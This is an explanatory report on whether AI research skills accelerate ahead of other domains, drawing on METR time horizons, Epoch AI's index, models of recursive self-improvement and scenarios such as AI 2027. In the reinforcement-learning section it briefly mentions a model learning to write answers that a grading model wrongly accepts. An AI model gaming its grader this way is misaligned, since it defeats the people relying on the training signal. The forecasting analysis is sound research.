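# Whether AI capabilities relevant to AI research accelerate ahead of other domains

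## What is being compared, and what counts as being ahead

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use AI models to write code, launch and monitor training runs, and help researchers interpret experiments. If that help produces a better model sooner, and the better model helps more, each improvement could speed up the next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of AI use among its own researchers, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Others use the term more strictly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human involvement. People still direct the work at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it meets the loose definition but not the strict one.

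Progress could also be faster because companies have raised their spending on computing power and changed how they train models. The order in which abilities improve may help to tell these causes apart. If AI is speeding up its own development, coding and machine-learning engineering should accelerate first, because those skills are used to build AI, and other abilities should follow once the better models arrive. A new training method should improve whatever tasks suit it, whether or not they are useful for AI research. More spending should improve the abilities that companies spend it on. If most abilities depend on one underlying factor, they should improve more or less together, with no lasting order.

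Coding fits nearly all of these accounts because it is the daily work of AI research, a computer can check the result by running tests, and customers pay for it. A lead in coding therefore does little to distinguish between them. Mathematics is more informative because a computer can often check it but an AI laboratory seldom needs it. Research judgement is also more informative because laboratories badly need it but nobody can check it quickly.

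### Sorting the tasks

Research-relevant capabilities are the skills used to build an AI system. They include software engineering, which is writing, repairing and maintaining code, and machine-learning engineering, the more specialised work of training models and making them run fast. Research projects also require choosing a question, designing an experiment and interpreting its results. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, calls these "AI R&D-relevant" capabilities, as in the title of a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

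| Domain | A typical test | Part of building AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering | Repair a reported fault in an open-source code library | Yes |
| Machine-learning engineering | An eight-hour engineering project on a model | Yes |
| Research projects | Design a new way to evaluate AI models | Yes |
| Mathematics | Problems with known answers, from contests up to research level | Borderline |
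| Cybersecurity | Find and exploit a weakness in a computer system | Borderline |
| Computer use | Operate ordinary programs through screen, mouse and keyboard | Borderline |
| Science questions | Doctoral-level multiple choice in biology, chemistry and physics | Little |
| Office work | Prepare documents and spreadsheets | Little |
| Physical tasks | Control a robot that handles objects | Hardly at all |

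Cybersecurity is the hardest domain to place. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one, and METR's best-known collection of tasks mixes security tasks with programming tasks. But building an AI system seldom involves breaking into other systems, so cybersecurity belongs with the other domains, though a gain there is weak evidence of progress in fields far from AI research. Mathematics and computer use are also borderline, but less so, because researchers need some of both, though rarely the kind that benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) contain.

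The skill a task requires is a better guide than its subject to whether it is relevant to AI research, because skill is what would carry over into building the next model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, gives examples of tasks whose subject and skill differ. One involves a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another is to make a tool that tests trades on past data thirty times faster by writing code for graphics processors. Their subjects are chemistry and finance, but both require programming, and the second is close to what AI engineers do.

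The category can also be too broad. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update counted scoring philosophical arguments among the judgement tasks relevant to automating AI research. Good researchers do weigh arguments, but so do judges and editors, and if every exercise of judgement counts as research-relevant, hardly any intellectual work is left to compare it with. Success rates also vary within the core of the category. OpenAI estimates that its agents, models that work through many steps on their own, succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. Any average for "AI research" therefore depends on the mix of tasks included.

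### Level, rate and timing

A domain is ahead in level if models score higher on it than on another domain at a given date. It is ahead in rate if its scores are rising faster, and ahead in timing if its scores began to accelerate earlier. Acceleration here means a lasting increase in the rate, so a one-time jump after which scores resume their old slope does not count.

The three can come apart, as in these invented figures for two domains on a shared scale:

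| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 180 |
| Coding | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 170 |

Science leads in level throughout. Coding sped up after year 1 and science after year 3, so coding is two years ahead in timing. Coding leads in rate only in the second and third years, when it gains 20 points a year and science gains 10. Both gain 10 points in the first year and 20 in the fourth. Comparing only the latest scores would therefore put science first, and comparing only the last year's gains would show a tie. The second comparison would miss the two years when coding gained faster, which are the years that bear on the cause.

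Timing also depends least on the choice of scale. If Epoch AI or METR counted every science point double, the level and the rate for science would both change, but the bend would stay at year 3. Smoothly stretching the scale cannot move or create a sharp bend, but it can turn steady growth into gradual acceleration, since a straight line on a logarithmic scale is an exponential curve on an ordinary one. So how the scale was constructed matters a good deal for gradual changes.

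### Two ways to put unlike tasks on one scale

Raw scores from different tests do not fit into a table like the one above. The Second Thoughts newsletter essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example that one might have guessed 2015 speech-recognition scores from those of 2013, but nobody could have guessed that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

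METR's solution is to measure the difficulty of a task by the time it takes a person. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, from one-second choices to projects of many hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The length of a task, *t*, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then tries each task about eight times, and the researchers count every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally they fit a curve:

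P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at x = 0. The fit finds *h* for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms and a β of 0.86, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour ones. This slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The best models' 50% horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and METR (2026) found the same rate after revising the task collection.

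A time horizon depends on whose time one counts. On repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. If coding had a two-hour horizon and some other field a thirty-minute one, the gap might come from differences between the people who were timed.

Some doublings in time horizon are easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models, so a tenfold gain from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR estimated time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024). Most of that gain was in the range where longer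 tasks are barely harder, so it may overstate how quickly the models improved.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, does without human working times. It adapts item response theory, the statistics behind many aptitude tests, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the standard form, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies to mathematics, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

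P(correct) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates abler models from weaker ones. If θ equals *b* the chance is 50%, whatever *a* is. A model two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance when *a* is 1, 73% when *a* is 0.5 and 98% when *a* is 2.

The ECI uses whole benchmarks in place of single questions. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be placed on one scale if other models were tested on both. The method assumes that a single general factor captures a model's ability, so specialisation shows up as error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, did better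 than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

The resulting scores have no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI scaled its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match the ECI. This choice is harmless within one index, but it means that both indices show a 20-point gain between those models by construction, so comparing them can't show whether mathematics or general ability grew more over that period. Only the shape of each line between and beyond those two points is informative.

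The ECI and the time horizon are nonetheless closely related. Ho and colleagues found that the formula exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is a model's ability on their scale, predicts METR's horizons in minutes well (R² = 0.85). It gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, whose ability is 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, whose ability is 2.65. Both are close to METR's own figures. Steady gains on the index thus correspond to regular doublings of the horizon. Comparing one domain's horizon with another's index would therefore show "acceleration" in the first and none in the second, but only because the scales differ.

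### Saturation and late starts

Both methods try to correct a defect of single benchmarks, which can hide progress when scores are close to the maximum (saturation) or when the test is far too hard. Suppose coding and science both improve by one unit of ability a year, with *a* equal to 1 on both tests, but coding starts one unit below its test's difficulty and science three units below. In the first year the coding score rises from 27% to 50% and the science score from 5% to 12%, so coding seems to improve about three times as fast. In the fourth year coding rises only from 88% to 95%, while science rises from 50% to 73%. Coding seems to have led and then slowed while science sped up, though neither changed pace. Start dates can also mislead. A benchmark, old or new, can show a change of pace in 2024 only if testers have also run it on models from well before then, and a short early record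 may miss the change. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning code, but had only about a year of scores on it from before reasoning models.

Benchmarks saturate most in the domains where models are strongest, which tends to make the leading domain's lead harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the expanded task collection "nearly saturated". Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real. METR's November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

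### The dates that matter

The first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, came in late 2024. OpenAI previewed o1 in September and released it in December. Epoch AI dates a speed-up in the ECI, METR's horizons and its own mathematics index to about this time. The timing alone does not show what caused the speed-up because, as Epoch also notes, several things changed within the same few months. These included heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

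Coding agents became practical in 2025, though no single launch marks the change. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) cites a rise in the 50% horizon on software and related research tasks from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August of that year. AI could hardly have done much of the work of AI research before then, so 2025 is the earliest plausible start for a strong self-improvement effect.

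The third date is October 2025, the start of a second speed-up, which METR has measured at one company. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, as quoted by The Indian Express, scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimated speed-up also depends partly on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on public models alone, one could argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

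The choice of baseline also matters. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's overall comparison is with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Reasoning models arrived during the baseline period. If Anthropic's scores began rising faster when they arrived, as scores did in the wider record, the baseline averages a slower period with a faster one, and a doubling of that average pace overstates the change from the pace of 2025.

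## The view that research skills lead because AI is improving itself

Some people expect research skills to pull ahead because AI can use them to improve itself. A model that writes better training code helps to produce its successor, while one that drafts better contracts only earns its developer money. If that help is large enough, gains in research skill should compound.

### The loop, step by step

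Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures for most steps of the self-improvement loop. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. Engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Research output then rises because people can try more ideas. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

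Better training methods should follow. For each release, Anthropic gives the new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. If such gains carried over to full-size training runs, the company could train a stronger model on the same chips. It is far from certain that they would, because the test uses a small model and a fixed goal, and a 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original code was very inefficient.

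The stronger model then starts the next round. People still choose which problems to work on, and Anthropic concedes that its models are weakest at this. But it argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current frontier models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If models take over that routine work, each person who sets directions can steer far more of it, even if the models never develop good judgement.

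*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, turns this reasoning into a sequence of milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, a system that does any coding task as well as the best engineer at an AI company, but faster and more cheaply. The next is a system that matches the best people at all the mental work of AI research, followed by one that far surpasses them at it, and finally a superintelligence that beats the best people at every mental task. Coding comes first because it is the narrowest of these jobs and because automating it makes the later milestones arrive sooner.

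The order of the milestones, however, follows from their definitions. A system can't do all of AI research without being able to code, or surpass people at everything without surpassing them at research. The substantive forecast is that the gaps between milestones will be short, because each one speeds up the research that leads to the next.

### Returns to research effort

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly further progress gets harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, put the condition in one number, *r*: how many times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. "Software" here covers everything except the chips, and a doubling means that the same chips do twice as much useful thinking. If *S* is software and *R* is cumulative effort, then

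*S* ∝ *R*^*r*

Once AI does all the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to *S*, so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and software grows exponentially. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a first doubling that takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days. If *r* is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If *r* stayed at 3, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 81 days. This is impossible, and Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software nears physical limits.

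Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from fields where Epoch AI could compare gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Their estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run, so they raise their guess for current AI to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew in all these fields, whereas the scenario holds it fixed. If AI automates all of AI research and the stock of chips stays constant, they put the chance of a runaway acceleration at 30% to 60%.

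That range includes values above and below the threshold, so the estimate does little to show whether the condition is met. The condition also applies only after full automation, which no company claims to have reached.

### A loop that starts before it shows

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops the requirement of full automation and borrows an idea from epidemiology. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. AI research amplifies itself if each gain in research ability causes more than one further gain of the same size. The reproduction number is

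R_AI = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research without bottlenecks. χ (chi), between 0 and 1, is the share of that gain that remains after testing, review and training. σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. With invented values of 3 for *a* and 1.2 for σ, a company that raised χ from 0.3 to 0.5 by reviewing AI-written code faster would raise *a*χ/σ from 0.75 to 1.25, crossing the threshold without a more capable model.

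Crossing the threshold need not change anything visible at first. Close to it, a small extra gain grows at a rate of roughly

λ ≈ *v*σ(R_AI − 1)/(1 + *v*σR_AI τ)

where *v* is the current pace of progress and τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement comes back in a new model. Suppose *v*σ is 1 a year, the delay is six months and R_AI is 1.1. The extra gain then grows by about 6% a year and needs more than ten years to double. No benchmark would pick that up. Fast progress is poor evidence too, since more chips and more staff raise *v* and leave R_AI alone.

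Burtsev adds that laboratories can pass the threshold together while each stays below it. If a gain at either of two laboratories produces a further gain 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at the other, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. Measurements inside a single laboratory would not detect this.

### Whether the order follows

Eth and Davidson measure software by how much it adds to AI's capacity for research, and Burtsev measures capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks. Both conditions concern only research, so they do not show that research skills lead other skills without a further assumption about how better training methods affect other domains.

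Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make that assumption explicit. They separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy but don't feed back into research. Better algorithms may improve both, or they may improve only the narrow ones while the broad ones stall, for instance for lack of good data.

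As a hypothetical example, suppose models gain 15 points a year on an index such as the ECI, half from software research and half from more computing power. If AI then doubles the pace of software research, the yearly gain from software rises from 7.5 to 15 points and the total gain to 22.5, in every domain where the new methods apply.

| Points gained a year (invented) | Before AI help | New methods feed every domain | New methods feed only checkable work |
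| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 15 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Mathematics | 15 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Science questions | 15 | 22.5 | 15 |
| Office work | 15 | 22.5 | 15 |

The even split is fairly close to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use. They assume that software efficiency triples each year and that a tripling adds about 7 points on the ECI. Their sources estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, which adds 9 or 10 points on the same scale.

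If training methods developed with AI's help improve models in every domain, research skills won't accelerate first. A better method would raise the same model's performance in coding and chemistry at about the same time. Coding may well be at a higher level, because models must be good at coding before they can help improve AI. But that lead exists before AI starts contributing to its own improvement, so it isn't evidence that AI is doing so.

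The speed-up might also fade, because in Cunningham and colleagues' model faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. In the simplest case that fits their figures, software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. A sudden doubling of effort then doubles the pace of software progress, but a year later the pace is only 20% above its old level. The invented index would gain 22.5 points a year at first, and that rate would fall to 16.5 after a year. To hold it at 22.5, research effort would have to grow ninefold every year instead of threefold. A one-time gain in productivity, however large, therefore speeds up progress only temporarily, and a lasting acceleration requires AI help that keeps growing.

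Research skills would accelerate first only if AI mostly finds improvements to research skills. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it in tasks that a computer can check in a closed loop, such as software, games and mathematics. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They find that training on a model's own output works for code and mathematics, where something reliable can check the answers, but degrades elsewhere, and that people are still needed to choose research directions.

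But the order in which skills advance depends mostly on whether a computer can check the work, and little on how useful the skill is for building AI. This changes the prediction, because mathematics then joins the leading skills and research judgement falls behind. Spillovers could still close the gap later. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might happen to find a method for learning from far fewer examples, which would then help in every domain.

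A company might also train its models for research first because it expects those skills to help it build better models. Research skills would then lead because of how the company allocated its effort, and they could lead even if the expected improvement never came.

### What could hold the loop back

Coding is only part of research. If it takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it instant, output can at most double unless the other half also speeds up. Eth and Davidson use the same arithmetic to argue that once AI does 95% of the tasks, people can put twenty times as much effort into the remaining 5%. The remaining work therefore limits output much less near full automation than at half automation, which is one reason to expect small effects for a long time and then large ones quickly.

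Computing power may be the tighter limit, because experiments need chips no matter how many ideas there are to test. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

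Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale as more chips became available. If so, progress would slow down with a fixed stock of chips.

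Training time probably delays AI self-improvement but doesn't stop it. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the total stays under 20 months however many runs there are. At 75%, it stays under eight months. This requires the company to use part of its software gains to shorten runs, which leaves less for stronger models.

AI may also run out of improvements to find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and notes that several prominent researchers think agents have so far found only the easiest improvements. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however good the programmer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect progress to come in spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of training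 until that part nears its limit, and overall progress then slows until AI can help with the next part.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher and the first author of the time-horizon paper, tried in July 2026 to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies for research. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has sped up nothing else. In the simplest economic model, which multiplies coding and other work together, output per researcher rises by

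*U* = *M*^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

where *M* is the growth in code and β is the share of time that used to go on coding.

The result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily coding and other work can replace each other. If other work limits research tightly, researchers save so much time on coding that they must have moved most of it to other tasks. If it limits research loosely, they must be spending nearly all their time coding, and the speed-up per hour must be smaller.

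The calculation also bears on the bottleneck objection. If coding and other work were strictly tied together, code output could have at most doubled, but it rose eightfold. So either other work limits research less than the objection implies, or much of the new code is not useful.

Kwa estimates that if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. It falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 if the AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the middle estimate from an earlier METR trial. He settles on about 2.5. He also assumes that researchers spend their time where it helps most, which he admits is doubtful. In the METR trial, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%.

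Kwa reports in a footnote that his colleague Nate Rush disagrees. Rush finds a doubling of one researcher's output plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, and "the argument falls apart". Kwa's simplest formula would then give a gain of about 1.6. Rush also doubts that the count covers the right group of people.

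Research progress depends on computing power as well as people. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, to convert his labour speed-up of 2.83 into an overall speed-up of 1.77. Rush's figure would give about 1.3. Both are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had sped up its research progress by well under a factor of two.

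In the invented example, a 1.77-fold speed-up of the software half would raise yearly progress from 15 points to about 21, and a 1.3-fold speed-up would raise it to about 17. An overall speed-up of 1.9-fold, METR's estimate for Anthropic since October 2025, would require a 2.8-fold speed-up of the software half. Kwa's figures can explain part of that acceleration, and more computing power or other changes would have to explain the rest.

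### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three effects:

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on AI ability) > 1

The return to research is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is taken to be 1. The effect of software on the ECI is taken to be 6.5, the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of computing power, on the assumption that better software and more chips raise ability in the same way. The effect of the ECI on research productivity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the ECI must make research at least about 15% more productive.

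To see how close companies are to the threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave no clear benefit at the start, and they accept for the sake of argument the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. The gain is then about 9% a point, which is below the threshold.

The same figures show how much each point gives back. A point that makes research 9% more productive eventually returns about 0.56 of a further point through better software, and that gain returns a smaller one in turn. The results with Kwa's and Rush's figures in place of the staff's are much lower:

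| Source of the estimate | Overall speed-up of research | Returned by each ECI point | Eventual total from one outside point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's staff, at face value | 4 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| Kwa, simplest model | 1.77 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| Rush's code estimate in Kwa's formula | 1.3 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Needed for the loop to sustain itself | about 12 | 1 | no limit |

A loop well below the threshold can therefore still add to progress from other sources. The staff's fourfold figure is the least reliable of the three. Staff reported it for their own tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

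The inputs are rough in other ways. The tripling of software efficiency is an estimate from 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on the middle effect, though they think it is rising. An average over 16 points would hide a recent increase, and most of Anthropic's increase in code is recent. It reached 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second.

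Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. In a note on METR's site, two of them add that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 considered such an acceleration possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, gave 8%.

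### What would count for the view, and against it

If research skills lead because AI is improving itself, AI progress in software and machine-learning engineering should speed up in 2025 or later, after coding agents became practical, and progress in fields such as science and office work should speed up one or two model generations after that. Progress should also speed up in research skills that nobody can check quickly, such as choosing which experiment to run. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability should fall faster than threefold a year, which more spending on chips cannot cause by itself. If this self-improvement is getting stronger, each new ECI point should add more to research productivity than the last, with the gain per point rising from 9% or less towards 15%.

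The view would lose support if progress in mathematics sped up as early and as sharply as progress in coding, or if the speed-up in coding dated from late 2024, too early for AI improving itself to explain it. It would also lose support if software efficiency kept improving at its old pace and spending on chips accounted for the speed-up. If other fields still hadn't followed after several model generations, only the narrow version of the view would remain plausible. If every domain sped up in the same few months of 2026, AI might still be improving itself, but research skills would not have accelerated first.

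## The view that new training methods favour tasks whose answers can be checked

Coding may also lead because models are easy to train on it. Reinforcement learning improves a model at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI companies began to use much more of it in 2024. If that is the main cause, both coding and mathematics would have pulled ahead, even if coding were no use for building AI.

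### How a check becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned to write by predicting text. The trainers collect tasks that each come with a check, such as a programming problem with a set of tests, and have the model try each task many times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program gives each attempt a reward *r*, which is 1 if the attempt passes the check and 0 if it fails. In the simplest version, training then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by this amount for each attempt *y*:

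Δ*w* = η(*r* − *r̄*)∇log *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model produces attempt *y*, and ∇log *p*(*y*) is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more probable. The term *r̄* is the average reward over all attempts at the task, and η (eta) sets the step size.

If the model tries a problem 16 times and passes four times, *r̄* is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts with a factor of 0.75 and each failing attempt with a factor of −0.25. The model becomes slightly more likely to work as it did in the four passing attempts and less likely to work as it did in the other twelve, without needing to be shown a correct solution.

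If all 16 attempts fail, every *r* equals *r̄* and the model learns nothing. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, 16 attempts have only a 1.6% chance of including a pass. The model therefore learns most from tasks it can already do some of the time. It also learns slowly from long projects, because a single mark at the end doesn't show which step went wrong.

Each answer has to be quick to check because training requires so many checks. A round of 10,000 tasks with 16 attempts each needs 160,000 checks. If a set of tests takes ten seconds to run, 1,000 computers finish in under half an hour. If a skilled person needs thirty minutes for each attempt, the same round takes 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of one person's work. People also make mistakes. If reviewers give the wrong verdict 30% of the time, the average gap in reward between good and bad attempts shrinks to 40% of its true size, and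 trainers need roughly six times as many attempts for an equally reliable signal.

Coding and mathematics meet these conditions unusually well. Many open-source projects come with tests, and a computer can compare a mathematical answer with the known one or check a formal proof line by line. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. A company can train a second model to imitate human reviewers and mark answers, but the model in training may then learn to write answers that the second model wrongly accepts.

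### What should speed up, and when

On this view, progress in both coding and mathematics should speed up around the release of the first reasoning models in late 2024. Scores may also jump once, because a model that has learned to work through problems in steps improves immediately wherever that helps, while further gains depend on further training. Progress should be slower on tasks whose answers cannot be checked quickly, including those that matter most to AI research.

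| Kind of work | Quick check? | Used to build AI? | If training methods set the order | If AI self-improvement sets the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairing code that has tests | Yes | Yes | Speeds up in late 2024 | Speeds up from 2025 |
| Mathematics with known answers | Yes | Seldom | Speeds up in late 2024 | Follows coding |
| Choosing which experiment to run | No | Yes | Lags | Speeds up with or soon after coding |
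| Drafting a contract | No | No | Lags | Follows a model generation or two later |

How quickly an answer can be checked depends more on the task than on its field. A computer can mark a multiple-choice chemistry exam instantly, but a chemist who chooses a molecule to make may wait months to learn whether it was a good choice. AI scores on science questions could therefore rise along with coding ability while AI's ability in laboratory science lags.

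The view is hard to test because most benchmarks, as Lee points out, consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. Those properties also make tasks easy to train on. Benchmarks can show checkable work speeding up, but they contain little of the work that should lag if the view is right.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A flexible curve always fits past scores at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit to the past is weak evidence of acceleration. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI instead compared how well different curves predicted later scores that had played no part in the fit. It used four measures:

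- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- a mathematics index that combines contest problems with FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems
- an index made from WeirdML, which tests machine-learning code on unusual datasets

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, *y* is the score, *t* is the number of years since the first observation, and the other values are fitted parameters.

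| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with an optional bend | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Speeds up very gradually |
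| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Speeds up |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Speeds up in proportion to the gain so far |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at date *t*₀ |

For the ECI, the researchers first fitted the curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. They then added the next model, fitted the curves again and made new predictions, repeating this to the end of the record. They measured the errors at the next model and over 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had decided beforehand to use the six-month error as the main measure.

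They also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best score day by day, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four. They then dropped single models or blocks of days to see whether the best curve would change. They describe this check as approximate, not a formal statistical test.

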